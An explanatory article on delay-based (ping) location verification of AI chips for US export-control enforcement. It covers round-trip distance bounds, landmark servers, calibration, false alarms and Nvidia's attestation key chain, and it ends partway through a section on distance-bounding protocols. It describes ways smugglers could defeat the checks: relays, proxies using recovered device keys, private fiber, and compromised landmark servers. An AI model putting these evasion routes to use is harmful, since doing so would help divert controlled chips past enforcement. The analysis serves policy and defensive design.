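# Delay-based location verification of AI chips when chip signatures can be forged

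## Why the location of AI chips is checked, and how the check works

Delay-based location verification is a way to remotely check roughly where an AI chip is. Policy researchers also call it ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply must have come from nearby, and a digital signature on the reply should show which chip sent it. Much of the interest comes from the United States, where lawmakers want a way to find AI chips smuggled into China.

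The signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign as that chip, so a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. How much of the check still works after a key is stolen depends on which parts rely on timing and which rely on the key.

### Why regulators want to know

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), designed by Nvidia and a few other firms and installed by the thousand in data centers. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is uncertain because any estimate of the total depends on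 a guess at how much smuggling nobody has detected. The more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed give only a minimum.

The trade is hard to police because factories outside the United States make most of the chips sold abroad, and a chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls,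 has a small budget and outdated technology for tracking the chips.

*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a company now at the center of a US smuggling investigation, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers needed no export license because Megaspeed was nominally a Singapore company. In November 2026 the US government began to require licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. But a license only determines where a chip is allowed to go. Suppose an exporter registers a chip to a data center in Singapore and a smuggler then moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The paperwork still lists the chip in Singapore, but it is now a diverted chip, meaning one that has gone to a place or user its export authorization does not cover.

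A location check would give investigators a lead and make smuggling more expensive, though it would not bring that chip back. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worth having for these reasons even if some smugglers can evade it. It cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has no power or network connection and nobody can time its replies.

### Why not GPS or IP addresses

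The more familiar ways of locating a device work badly against an owner who wants to cheat. With GPS, the device calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it. Those signals often don't reach inside a data center, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of faking them at as little as $200. An IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, is even weaker evidence because an owner can route traffic through a machine in another country so that the other machine's address appears instead.

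*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares methods of tracking chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, only physical inspections and timed checks met all four criteria, and timed checks were the cheaper way to find diverted chips.

Timing is distinctive because a cheater can push the measurement in only one direction. A chip's owner can always delay a reply, but nobody can make a reply from Shenzhen arrive sooner than light could carry it.

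### One check, from challenge to verdict

The check needs a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place that sends challenges to chips and times the replies. For example, a landmark server in Singapore would run a single check on a chip, called chip X, as follows.

1. The landmark server generates a challenge, a long random number that nobody could have predicted, sends it to the address registered for chip X, and starts a clock.
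2. Chip X receives the challenge and signs it with its device key, a private signing key unique to that one chip. It sends the signed reply back. Security engineers call a signed statement of this kind, by which a chip proves its identity and state to a remote party, an attestation.
3. The reply arrives and the landmark server stops the clock. The elapsed time is the round-trip time, or RTT. It includes the time the chip spent on signing as well as the travel in both directions.
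4. The landmark server checks the signature against the public counterpart of chip X's device key, which the manufacturer has certified as belonging to that chip. The clock has already stopped, so this step can take as long as it likes.
5. The landmark server turns the round-trip time into a distance bound, the greatest distance at which the answering device can be, by multiplying half the time by the top speed of a signal. It compares the result with the place where the owner registered the chip.

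In some versions, the chip starts the exchange instead. The IAPS report describes this choice as an implementation detail that may affect security.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a valid reply comes back after 4 milliseconds, the signal’s round trip was at most 1,200 km, so the answering device is within 600 km of the landmark server. The chip passes the check because the device cannot be in Shenzhen, a 5,200 km round trip from Singapore that takes light more than 17 milliseconds.

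A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, a circle that includes both Shenzhen and Singapore. The chip may have moved, or a busy network may have delayed the message. A slow reply therefore cannot prove diversion. Because a single fast reply is enough to rule it out, a sensible operator would repeat the check many times and keep the fastest result. A chip that never replies quickly, or that stops replying at all, warrants investigation.

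Even a good result gives only a rough location. A circle of 600 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, and the IAPS report puts the precision of delay-based methods at anywhere from 10 km to 1,000 km. This would work poorly for finding a chip that could be anywhere, but export enforcement only needs to confirm that a chip is not in a restricted country, which the IAPS report treats separately as the anti-smuggling problem. A circle that stops well short of China is enough for that.

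The operator also has to decide how slow a reply can be and still pass. Signals travel through glass fiber, where light is slower than in a vacuum, and they wait at switches, so the limit has to allow for these delays. The timing slack is the part of the allowed round-trip time that an honest reply doesn't need, which a cheater can use to cover extra distance. If an honest chip could answer in 2 milliseconds and the operator accepts anything under 10, the slack is 8 milliseconds.

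### Two claims in one verdict

When chip X passes, the natural way to put the result is "chip X is within 600 km of the landmark server". That sentence joins two claims with quite different support:

1. Some device answered this challenge from within 600 km.
2. That device was chip X.

Physics supports the first claim, that something within 600 km answered. A correct reply depends on the challenge, so no one could have composed it before the challenge arrived, and neither the challenge nor the reply could have travelled faster than light. The claim holds only if the landmark server's random numbers are unpredictable, its clock is accurate, and it is where its operator thinks it is. The claim doesn't depend on the chip, so it would hold even if every device key leaked.

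Cryptography only partly supports the second claim. A valid signature shows that whoever signed the challenge had chip X's device key. It shows that chip X itself signed the challenge only if the key exists nowhere outside the chip. This rests on an engineering assumption that the chip can keep the key secret from an owner who has physical access to it and may have a government's resources.

As long as the assumption holds, the two claims reinforce each other. A smuggler might leave a relay in Singapore, a device that forwards challenges to a distant chip and passes its replies back. The relay is close to the landmark server but cannot sign, so it has to send the challenge to Shenzhen and wait at least 17 milliseconds for the reply. That delay reveals the relay unless the operator has allowed too much slack. The timing therefore limits how far away the reply could have been signed, not just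 how far away the last machine to forward it could be.

The check locates a device key, so it locates the chip only if the key cannot leave the chip. A recovered key is a device key that someone has obtained, by whatever route. With a recovered key, the smuggler can replace the relay with a proxy, a device near the landmark server that uses the key to answer without contacting the chip in Shenzhen. The reply is fast and the signature is valid. The first claim is true because there is a device in Singapore, but the second is false, and examining the timing or the signature more closely will not reveal that.

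### Where matters stand in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its text in March 2026. That text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

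Timed checks are one of about four options under the March text, and periodic on-site audits are another. Commerce decides which to require, and could comply with the law without choosing timed checks.

The Chip Security Act could become law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on December 3 to attach the act and two other export-control bills. The text of the package was not yet out on December 4. On December 5, McGuire thought Congress would likely pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

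Nvidia has built its own version of the check. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described it as an optional software update that would use time delay together with the GPUs' confidential computing features, which let a chip attest to its identity. Nvidia announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for newer companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power, known as "neocloud" providers, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

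Nvidia says the software covers over 100,000 data center GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. The tool has also had little chance to catch anyone, since customers who are diverting chips have little reason to volunteer for it, so the new requirement will be a better test.

Transformer reports that the check was also demonstrated successfully on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center GPU, with ordinary landmark servers rented from Google's Cloud Run service. Renting landmark servers saves an operator the cost of building them. Transformer's account does not name the builders or give round-trip times, so it supports the claim that an H100 can take part in such a check but does not show how tight a distance bound it can achieve.

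The semiconductor industry has doubted that location checks are ready to be required by law. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups sent a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

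Foster, who designed computer chips when he worked as a physicist, has disputed this from the beginning. Before the bill came out, he told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In November 2026 he added that Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

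Foster has the stronger argument on whether a chip can answer a timed challenge, since Nvidia is very unlikely to require its customers to use a tool that cannot work. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is modest compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, according to a Financial Times investigation, reached China in three months.

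The strongest part of the industry's complaint is that the method is untested, at least against a determined cheater. IAPS researchers, who favor the method, acknowledge that moderately and highly capable adversaries could still manipulate it. Neither a demonstration with a cooperative chip nor a private assurance that the feature can be built shows that it would withstand such adversaries. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already embedded in its processors. This is a good answer to the worry that a location check would need years of chip redesign, but it also means that the second claim, that the answering device was chip X, depends on a secret inside hardware the smuggler already has.

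## What a round-trip time proves about distance

The distance bound follows from one inequality:

d ≤ v × (RTT − t) / 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark server to the answering device, v is the top speed of a signal, and t is the time the device needs to produce its reply. The rest of the round-trip time is travel. The formula divides by two because the challenge and the reply each travel at least d. This holds even if their routes differ in length, since a detour only adds travel time.

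The signal speed v is about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, because light travels about a third slower in glass. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 150 km to the distance bound at vacuum speed and 100 km at fiber speed. Timing slack adds distance at the same rate, so an operator who allows 8 milliseconds of slack gives a cheater up to 800 km of extra distance over fiber, or 1,200 km over a radio or laser link.

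The operator should set t, the time subtracted from each measurement, to no more than the shortest time in which any device could produce the reply. Suppose a chip usually takes 3 milliseconds to sign a challenge, and the operator subtracts 3 milliseconds from every measurement. A cheater who finds a way to sign in 1 millisecond gains 2 milliseconds, enough to cover another 200 km of fiber each way. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but it makes the bound looser.

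Signing is only part of the delay at the chip's end. According to IAPS's implementation outline, most AI chips cannot run the exchange by themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to pass the messages along. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) adds that each reply also goes through the server's operating system, drivers and network card, all of which make its timing less regular.

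### Why only a fast reply counts

A dishonest device can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, so it can appear farther away than it is but not closer. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) uses this asymmetry to check the locations of servers in an anonymity network. It sends 200 messages between each pair of servers and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion and detours also only add time.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that a slow reply cannot show that a machine is outside a forbidden region, because the machine's owner could have added the delay. A landmark server in Shenzhen would thus be of little use for showing that a chip is outside China. A chip that replied slowly could be in Singapore, or it could be near the server, with its owner delaying the reply. Landmark servers are most useful near the places where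 chips are allowed to be.

Added delay is more dangerous when an operator estimates a chip's most probable location than when the operator only limits how far away it could be. Many geolocation systems convert each delay into an estimated distance and pick the point that best fits all the estimates. An attacker who delays replies to only some servers can push that point away from the true location. *Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) tested such attacks and found a trade-off between forging a location accurately and escaping detection. According to IAPS's summary of the results, an attacker could move the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going undetected, and the chance was higher over shorter distances.

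The remedy is a fixed time limit. If a reply is too slow to rule out a restricted country, the operator treats the chip as not cleared, whatever the cause of the delay. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend the same rule in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, where regulators could assume that a chip is in a restricted location if the measurements cannot exclude it. A cheater then gains nothing by adding delay, but the rule also penalizes honest owners with bad connections.

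### Fiber speed or vacuum speed

The choice of v can change the verdict, as an example from IAPS shows. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The example uses a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, or a round trip of 9.33 milliseconds, based on real network measurements. At fiber speed, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, so it cannot be in China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the bound to 4,848 km, an area that includes both Japan and much of China. The operator then cannot confirm that the chip is outside China and has a reason to investigate.

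At vacuum speed, however, the 4.665 milliseconds in the first result allows a distance of about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the reply from Tokyo no longer excludes Shanghai.

In practice, a cheater in Shanghai would struggle to use this gap. Light in a vacuum takes about 9.1 milliseconds to travel from Osaka to Shanghai and back, which leaves less than 0.3 milliseconds for signing the challenge and for all the equipment along the way. The link would also have to be almost perfectly straight. Still, the fiber bound excludes Shanghai only if we assume the cheater has no such link. The bound also only narrowly excludes the nearest part of China, by the North Korean and Russian borders, which is about 1,000 km from Osaka.

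| Round-trip time | Bound at fiber speed | Bound at vacuum speed | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | One millisecond of slack |
| 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | Tokyo to Osaka, measured |
| 17.3 ms | 1,730 km | 2,600 km | Singapore to Shenzhen, straight line in a vacuum |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km | Singapore to Shenzhen, straight fiber |
| 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,270 km | Shanghai to Osaka, measured |

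Assuming vacuum speed everywhere would be the safest policy, but many honest chips would fail the check. After experiments with real measurements, IAPS researchers thought it might leave more than half of the chips near a landmark server uncleared. Internet signals rarely travel in a straight line or at full fiber speed, so an honest reply often takes longer than the stricter time limit allows.

A closer landmark server mostly removes the dilemma. With one in Singapore, any limit below 17 milliseconds excludes Shenzhen even if signals travel at vacuum speed. Excluding all of China would take a limit of about 13 milliseconds, because Hainan is about 2,000 km away. A well-connected chip in Singapore should easily meet either limit. Locations near borders are harder to verify. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so to exclude Kaliningrad, a landmark server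 in Gdansk would need replies within 1 millisecond assuming fiber speed, or 0.67 milliseconds assuming vacuum speed, including the time the chip takes to sign.

### How much slack honest chips need

The limit also has to be loose enough for honest chips to pass. Rajaraman and colleagues turn this requirement into a distance. Let T be the slowest reply that the operator accepts and T_min the fastest reply that an honest chip ever gives. A cheater who can always match T_min can then hide a relay at the end of a fiber of length

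d = v × (T − T_min) / 2

where v is the speed of light in fiber. Making the typical reply faster does not help if the gap between the fastest and slowest honest replies stays the same.

In one simulated design, each chip has its own 5G radio and the landmark server is next to the core of the local 5G network. On an ordinary 5G network, the fastest honest reply took about 17 milliseconds, but the operator had to accept replies of up to 56 milliseconds to pass 99.9% of honest attempts. By the formula, that 39-millisecond gap could hide more than 3,900 km of fiber, which is 1,300 km more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. On a low-latency form of 5G that factories use for machinery, the gap was 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km.

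The formula was pessimistic for ordinary 5G. In simulations of the relays themselves, every relayed reply was late once the fiber reached 2,000 km, because few replies were as quick as the fastest honest one. But relays of 1,000 km or less almost always went undetected on ordinary 5G. A phone or chip there can transmit only once every 10 milliseconds, so a reply that reaches the radio a few milliseconds late often leaves in the same slot as an honest one. On the low-latency network, every relayed reply was detected from 300 km. These figures come from a simulated cell with one chip and no other traffic, so a busy data center could need a longer time limit.

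An internet-based check can reduce its slack without new radios by using the fastest of many replies. An honest chip then needs only one fast reply, so the operator can set T close to T_min.

### Combining several landmark servers

Timing a reply to one landmark server places the device somewhere inside a disk on the map. With a second landmark server, the device must be where the two disks overlap. For example, suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. At fiber speed, it is within 400 km of Singapore, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur. If it also answers a server in Jakarta in 11 milliseconds, it is within 1,100 km of Jakarta. That rules out Kuala Lumpur, which is almost 1,200 km from Jakarta, but not Singapore, which is about 900 km away.

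If a cheater delays the reply to one server, that server's disk grows and the others don't change. The true location is always in the overlap of the disks as long as the landmark servers are honest and no signal travels faster than the assumed speed. The method also assumes that one device answers all the servers. A smuggler with a recovered key could violate this assumption by placing a separate proxy near each server.

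The size of the overlap depends mostly on the nearest landmark server. Alpay and Alpay found this when they tried to locate rented GPUs. In their first attempt, they timed messages between one machine and 30 reference points. The smallest disk had a radius of 3,168 km. The overlap excluded nine decoy sites around the world but was too large to distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik.

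RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small volunteer-hosted measuring devices, gave much better results. 169 of its devices timed a connection to a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's high-end data center GPUs. The nearest device got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a disk with a radius of 79 km. Together, the measurements placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center and excluded all 11 decoys. The same method with 167 devices placed an older V100 GPU within 270 km of its claimed site, where the nearest honest device gave a disk with a radius of 298 km.

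These are good results for a network that wasn't designed to track chips. But the measuring devices timed an open port on the server, not a signed reply from the GPU, and nobody was trying to falsify the measurements. The results therefore show how precisely timing can locate a cooperative machine. Alpay and Alpay use a separate fingerprint to identify the GPU itself.

A landmark server in the same building as the chip could make the distance bound much tighter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the landmark could be another secured AI chip, so that chips in known locations would help check their neighbors.

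### Strict bounds and calibrated curves

A disk calculated by assuming that signals travel at fiber speed is usually far too large. Kohls and Diaz put real internet speeds between 22% and 67% of the speed of light in a vacuum, so only the fastest routes approach the fiber limit. Researchers can get smaller disks by measuring how the network behaves.

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) calibrates distance against delay in two steps. First, each landmark server times replies from many servers at known places, and the operator plots distance against delay. A curve drawn along the top of the points gives the greatest distance from which a reply has arrived within a given delay. Second, the landmark server times a reply from the device being checked and reads the device's maximum distance off the curve. In one example, replies that took 30 milliseconds came from between about 400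 and 1,500 km away. The strict fiber bound for that delay is 3,000 km, so the calibrated disk has half the radius.

The method was tested on 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States by calculating how far each device's true location could be from its claimed one. With calibrated curves, this distance was under 1,000 km for 95% of the devices, compared with 85% for an older method that fits a straight line to the points and 67% for the strict fiber bound.

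Using more landmark servers also helped. The calibrated method confirmed 45% of devices to within 100 km with 450 servers, compared with about 25% with 37 and 20% with 22.

Kohls and Diaz also use a calibrated curve, but they use it to estimate the most likely position. They tested it on 943 European servers in a working network and got a median error of 60 km. The average was 178 km, so a minority of the estimates were far off. In their simulations, the median error was 103 km and the method picked the right country 92% of the time. It did worst with small neighboring countries, placing about a fifth of the Dutch servers in Belgium. Errors like that could matter for a chip in Gdansk, which is near Russian territory, but would not for one in Singapore.

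Calibration weakens security because the curve describes honest users' connections, and a smuggler may have a faster one. A straight private fiber from Shenzhen to Singapore would carry a challenge and its reply in about 26 milliseconds. If an operator in Singapore used a curve like the one above, that reply would appear to come from no more than about 1,500 km away, and the diverted chip would pass. Using the strict bound would avoid this mistake, since a signal in fiber can travel the full 2,600 km and back in 26 milliseconds.

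IAPS's implementation outline recommends a curve with about 95% of the measured points below it, so about one ordinary connection in twenty is faster than the curve allows, even without a private line. A calibrated curve is useful for estimating where a chip is and noticing when it seems to have moved. To verify a chip's location against a well-funded smuggler, an operator should rely on the strict bound and put a landmark server close enough for that bound to rule out other locations.

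### Private fiber

The usual way to get a faster connection is to lease dark fiber, cable that a network company has laid but does not use. The customer attaches their own equipment and avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. At the same rates, 2,600 km of fiber would cost roughly $160,000 to $2.4 million a month, though undersea prices could be quite different. One line could serve thousands of chips, so a large smuggling operation could probably afford it, and a state might already own a suitable cable.

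Dark fiber carries light no faster than any other fiber, so it can at most let a cheater close the gap between ordinary internet speeds and the strict fiber bound. Beating the fiber bound requires a radio, laser or satellite link, and converting the signal from fiber and back uses up some of the time that such a link saves. Between Singapore and Shenzhen, sending the signal through a vacuum instead of straight fiber would save at most about 9 milliseconds.

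O'Gara and colleagues suggest having many landmark servers take many measurements, which would make it difficult to fake a single location consistently. Repeating measurements does little against private fiber, because the line is consistently fast. Adding landmark servers helps only if some are close enough to the permitted site to set a time limit that the private line cannot meet.

Investigators could also examine the route a message takes. IAPS proposes using tools such as traceroute, which lists the machines the message passes through, and asking internet providers for their records. This evidence could expose a careless smuggler. But when Gill and colleagues tested geolocation methods that used routes as well as delays, those methods did worse against an adversary than methods that used delays alone, because the adversary had more inputs to manipulate. An odd route is therefore a good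 reason to investigate a chip, but a normal-looking route does little to show that the chip is where its owner claims.

### Compromised landmark servers

The distance bound fails if the landmark server reports false data. An attacker who controls the server can report a 40-millisecond round trip as 2 milliseconds, which makes the disk too small, or claim that the server is in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen, which puts the disk in the wrong place. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmark servers moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

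Honest mistakes can do the same damage. One of the 169 devices that Alpay and Alpay used reported a reply in under a millisecond, although its registered location was much too far from the true site for that to be possible. The registered location was probably wrong. Intersecting all 169 disks would have excluded the true site, so they looked for the location that lay inside the most disks and discarded the outlier.

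Sheng and colleagues have a version of this with a guarantee. If an operator thinks that attackers control fewer than 10% of the landmark servers, the method discards the tightest 10% of the bounds in every direction. At least one of the bounds at or below the cutoff must then come from an honest server, so the true location cannot be outside the remaining region. The proof again assumes that no reply arrives faster than the calibrated curve allows. The method also produces a larger region, which is a serious drawback. In their tests, allowing for just 2% dishonest servers went with an error rate of 12%. Kohls and Diaz report that their method withstood about 20% malicious servers in simulations before it began to reject many honest ones.

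All of these defenses need several landmark servers whose results can be checked against each other. The cheapest plan for catching smugglers may not include them. As IAPS describes it, a single landmark server could cover a whole city or subregion in East Asia. Whoever took over that server could clear every chip in the area. A better design would have at least three independent landmark servers near each large group of chips and require most of them to receive a fast reply.

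The operator can also make a takeover harder. IAPS advises against placing landmark servers where a hostile government could physically access them, and suggests running the timing software in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that can prove which program it is running. Nvidia's version of the check uses the company's own servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. That reduces the number of parties that could tamper with the clocks, but regulators then have to trust Nvidia's measurements of its own customers.

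### False alarms

A strict limit will fail some chips that never moved, because some internet routes are slow even over fairly short distances. The IAPS researchers found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the average to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

Sheng and colleagues measured the trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting honest devices. They had 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba claim to be in the continental United States. A device passed if the test could rule out a true location more than 1,000 km from the claimed one. No false claim passed, but 5% of the honest devices failed with 450 landmark servers, and 20% failed with 22. Relaxing the threshold to 1,500 km reduced honest failures to 2% but let a tenth of the false claims through. In a fleet of 100,000 honest chips,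 a 5% failure rate would put 5,000 under suspicion. The rate for AI chips might be lower, because data centers usually have better connections than the places where volunteers keep measuring devices, but nobody has published one.

Some false alarms come from temporary conditions, such as a busy network, and repeating the measurement fixes those. The IAPS outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, with a time limit that honest replies miss once in a thousand attempts, a rule that permanently locked a chip after one miss would have locked 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 attempts.

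Their alternative gives each chip a short lease, a signed permission to keep computing that the operator renews after every successful check. One late reply then causes an honest owner a brief pause at most. The operator flags a chip only after at least 9 misses in its last 1,000 attempts, which would happen to an honest chip about once in a million such periods if its misses were independent. When they replayed their simulated measurements, this rule flagged none of the 20 honest chips and all 20 that answered through a relay with 100 km of fiber, even though most individual replies from that distance would have passed.

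Repeating the test does not help a chip that is in its declared location but always has a slow connection. Sheng and colleagues attribute their remaining failures to devices with poor links to neighboring networks, and those devices would fail again the next day. The operator can add a landmark server inside the same provider's network or send an inspector. Loosening the limit for that one site would be cheaper, but a smuggler could then ask for the same exception.

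## How a signature ties the reply to one chip, and how its key can be recovered

The operator relies on a signature to learn which device sent a fast reply. The result depends on what the chip signs, whether it signs before or after the clock stops, and whether anyone else can obtain its key.

### From Nvidia's root certificate to a signed reply

Nvidia's recent data center GPUs already sign statements about themselves. The feature is meant to let customers who rent a GPU verify that it is genuine and runs unmodified firmware before they send it secret data. A location check could use the same keys.

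According to Nvidia's introduction to confidential computing on the H100, the company burns a private key into the fuses of each GPU at the factory. It keeps the matching public key to make a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The private key is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, and the GPUs very likely sign with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm, on the standard curve P-384, which is the scheme Nvidia specifies in its documentation for switch hardware. For the newer Blackwell chips, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says the fused signing key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer.

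*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the five certificates that connect Nvidia to a signed statement from one GPU. The holder of each certificate signs the next.

1. The root certificate contains Nvidia's top-level public key. Nvidia signs this one itself, and anyone could make a similar-looking certificate, so a careful verifier uses its own trusted copy.
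2. The model certificate covers a GPU model.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the authority that certifies individual chips.
4. The device identity certificate contains the public counterpart of one chip's device key.
5. The attestation certificate contains the public counterpart of a second key, the attestation key. The chip derives this key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, and signs the certificate with its device key.

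The chip uses its attestation key to sign the final statement, called an attestation report. When chip X receives a challenge from the landmark server, it includes the challenge in the report before signing it. The landmark server checks the signature against the attestation certificate, follows the chain up to its own copy of the root, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It can also compare the report's 64 firmware and configuration records with the values Nvidia expects. The report doesn't record a time or a place, so all the evidence about location comes from the landmark server's clock.

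With a copy of the private attestation key, a cheater could sign as chip X until the operator required new firmware, which would change the derived key. With a copy of the private device key, they could certify new attestation keys for as long as Nvidia left the chip's certificate valid.

### The host processor carries the messages

The GPU is not connected directly to the internet. According to a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a challenge goes to a management library, then to the GPU's driver, and then to a small processor inside the GPU, which returns the signed measurements. The library and driver both run on the host CPU, the ordinary processor in the same server.

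The host CPU cannot forge a signature because it has no copy of the key. It can still delay a challenge, drop it, or relay it to a GPU somewhere else, such as from Singapore to Shenzhen. According to Intel's documentation, its attestation service requires the driver to run on the same server as the GPU, but that server can be remote from whoever wants the proof. This is sensible for renting a GPU in another country, but it means that attestation alone puts no limit on distance.

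IAPS recommends that the CPU only pass on messages the GPU has signed, and that the GPU's credentials be impossible to copy or use remotely. It also notes that some newer products place the CPU and GPU together, which limits how far apart they can be. This helps, but an owner could still put another computer in front of the combined unit.

The key also needs to be in a component that stays with the GPU. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing each chip's key in a trusted platform module (TPM), a component designed to protect keys, or in something similar. Many servers have a TPM on the motherboard. If the key were there, a smuggler could ship the GPUs to Shenzhen and leave the motherboards in Singapore, where they would pass every check. Fusing the key into the GPU itself avoids this problem.

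### Signing inside the timed exchange

In the simplest design, which O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip signs the challenge and anything else in the reply while the clock is running. The advantage of this design is that one message provides both the timing and the identity, so whoever answered in time must have had access to the key within that time.

Signing adds to the measured round-trip time. A constant signing time does little harm, because a chip in Shenzhen has to spend the same time on it. Variation in signing time gives a cheater slack. If honest chips take anywhere from 3 to 8 milliseconds to sign, the verifier has to allow for 8, so a cheater whose chip signs in 3 can have an extra 500 km of fiber between the chip and the verifier.

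An ordinary server processor can produce a P-384 signature in about a millisecond or less, though the small processor inside a GPU may well be slower. A complete attestation takes far longer. *EnclaveX* (2026), a study of confidential AI computing, timed 100 attestations, each covering an Nvidia H200 GPU and the protected virtual machine using it. They averaged 1.16 seconds, even though the software checking the evidence ran on the same machine to avoid network delays.

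At fiber speed, a round trip of 1.16 seconds gives a distance bound of 116,000 km, almost three times the circumference of the Earth. Subtracting the average would not solve the problem, because the standard deviation was 31 milliseconds, longer than the 26 milliseconds a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back over straight fiber. Keeping the fastest of many attempts would reduce the variation, but perhaps not by enough.

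These measurements overstate the delay in a location check, because they include collecting evidence from the CPU and checking all the evidence. A landmark server could do the checking after it had timed the reply. But the measurements do show that an operator shouldn't simply time the existing attestation process. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so the company has had little reason to make it fast or consistent in duration. It would be better to run the full attestation beforehand and have the GPU sign only a short reply during the timed exchange.

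### Timing first and signing afterwards

In their 1993 paper *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced a method that takes signing out of the timed exchange.

1. The chip picks a list of secret random bits. It sends the landmark server a commitment, a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The landmark server sends one random bit and starts the clock. The chip compares it with the first secret bit and immediately replies with 0 if the two are the same or 1 if they differ.
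3. They repeat this for every bit on the list, and the landmark server times each reply.
4. With the timing finished, the chip reveals its secret bits and signs a transcript of all the bits sent in both directions.
5. The landmark server checks the signature, the commitment, and whether every reply was both correct and on time.

A relay in Singapore doesn't know the secret bits, so it would have to guess each reply to answer in time. It could instead send the chip guessed challenges in advance and collect the replies, but any wrong guess would make the transcript the chip signs differ from the landmark server's. Either way, the relay has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

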